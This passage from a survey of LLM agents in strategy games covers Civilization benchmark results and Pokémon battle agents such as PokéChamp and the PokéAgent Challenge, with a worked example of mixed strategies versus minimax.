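| Claude Sonnet 4.5, full report | 1497 | $51.50 |
| Qwen-3.5, briefings | 1496 | $7.30 |
| MiniMax-M2.5, briefings | 1491 | $4.30 |
| Kimi K2.5, full report | 1436 | $8.20 |
| Qwen-3.5, full report | 1421 | $8.20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, briefings | 1398 | $36.40 |
| Null player | 1339 | None |

Strategy matters, because the null player trails the built-in AI by 161 points and would finish ahead of it only about 28 per cent of the time. The best models close this whole gap, but none is significantly better overall than the built-in AI's free rules. The null player is also a weak baseline, since it chooses research at random. Comparing the models with a fixed plan, such as always pursuing a science victory in a standard order, would better show how much their judgement adds.

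Briefings helped Kimi and Qwen but lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's rating by 99 points. Claude's ratings are based on only 28 games per version, but developers should still test a summarising step with the model that will read the summaries.

Andrews, Wilkinson and colleagues (2026) tested models without this division of labour in *CivBench*, a separate benchmark with the same name. The model plays Civilization VI and gives all the orders itself through 76 tools. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 together won 3 of 23 games against the built-in AI, and each game cost $31 to $229. The game and opponents differ from those in the Civilization V study, so the two designs cannot be compared directly from these results. Andrews and colleagues also did not include a scripted player that used the same tools.

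The instructions recommended checking rivals' progress towards victory every 20 turns, but the logs show that the models checked only every 30 to 75 turns. In 8 of the 20 defeats, the model made no check in the last 20 turns, although one would have revealed the threat. The models also carried out only about 58 per cent of their stated plans within ten turns, counting partly completed plans as half, though they may have had good reason to drop some of the others. A harness could prevent missed checks by running them itself and adding the results to the prompt.

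### Pokémon battles and PokéChamp

A Pokémon battle is much shorter, typically 20 to 100 turns, and a player has about nine options each turn. Two players each bring a team of six creatures and try to knock out the other's. Each turn, both players choose at the same time whether to attack or switch creatures. Much of the opponent's team is hidden until it comes into play, and attacks have random effects.

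Simultaneous moves call for mixed strategies. Suppose that the opponent has a Fire creature in play, which is weak to Water, and can switch to a Grass creature, which is weak to Ice. The player's chances of winning might be:

| Player's move | Opponent stays | Opponent switches |
|---|---|---|
| Water attack | 80% | 40% |
| Ice attack | 50% | 70% |

A minimax search scores each move by assuming the opponent makes the best reply to it. Here that gives a Water attack a 40 per cent chance of winning and an Ice attack 50 per cent, so the search always picks Ice. A player who randomly picks Water one time in three and Ice otherwise wins 60 per cent of the time, whatever the opponent does. Minimax underestimates the player's chances because it assumes the opponent sees the attack before replying, when in fact both choose at the same time.

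*PokéChamp* (Karten, Nguyen and Jin, 2025) uses a minimax search in which a language model proposes the agent's moves, predicts the opponent's, and evaluates the positions where the search stops. The search covers only the moves the model proposes or predicts, which keeps the tree small. Code adds damage calculations and statistics on what human players usually bring to battle.

Its predecessor, *PokeLLMon* (2024), won 48.6 per cent of 105 battles on the ranked ladder of Pokémon Showdown, an online battle simulator. This win rate is weak evidence of human-level play because, as *Human-Level Competitive Pokémon via Scalable Offline Reinforcement Learning with Transformers* (2025) points out, the ladder pairs players of similar rating. Anyone not far below human level wins about half the time. PokéChamp's rating of 1300 to 1500, which would place it in the top 10 to 30 per cent of players,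 is more informative, though it is only a projection.

Much of PokéChamp's strength seems to come from the search and the facts supplied by code. Using Llama 3.1, an open model with only 8 billion parameters, it won 64 per cent of its battles against PokéLLMon, which used the much stronger GPT-4o.

*PokaiTrainer* (2026) instead searches for an equilibrium, in the format where each side has two creatures in play. It won 89 of 150 best-of-three matches against people and settled at a rating of 1350 to 1400. PokéChamp played a different format, so the ratings are not comparable. Raising the typical thinking time from 2.7 to 23 seconds per decision did not clearly improve results against people.

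### The PokéAgent Challenge

*The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 competition with more than 100 teams. It was run by the developers of PokéChamp and of Metamon, a family of agents trained by reinforcement learning on human and self-play battles. Eight teams qualified for the final in each of two rule sets. Teams that built on the Metamon agents took 13 of the 16 places, and independent reinforcement-learning or search programs took the other three. No team that relied on an LLM's reasoning qualified.

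Time limits explain part of this result, because LLM agents often ran out of time or switched to a simpler method when time was short. The competition therefore shows that specialised programs are better under normal time limits, but it exaggerates how much better their decisions are. The organisers have since added a leaderboard with a much longer timer.

FoulPlay, one of the winners, resembles PokéChamp without the language model. It uses tree search, a hand-written function to value positions, and usage statistics to guess the opponent's hidden team. It narrows those guesses during the battle, for example by working out a creature's attributes from the damage it deals. FoulPlay won the final for the newer rule set by 50 battles to 14. This result shows that the three jobs PokéChamp gives to a language model can be done without one, although it is not a controlled test of PokéChamp's design.

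A Pokémon battle of about 24 turns is cheap to run with a language model, costing roughly $0.21 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and $0.01 with Qwen3.5 Plus. General benchmarks predict battle results poorly. Across 16 models, the average absolute correlation between the two was only 0.45, so a developer choosing a model should compare candidates in actual battles.

In the competition's other track, a race through the early part of the single-player game Pokémon Emerald, the winning team combined the two approaches in another way. It had an LLM break the route into subgoals and write a script for each, then trained a neural network to imitate the scripts and improved the network with reinforcement learning. The trained network finished in 40 minutes, compared with 89 minutes for the fastest agent that relied on an LLM during play.
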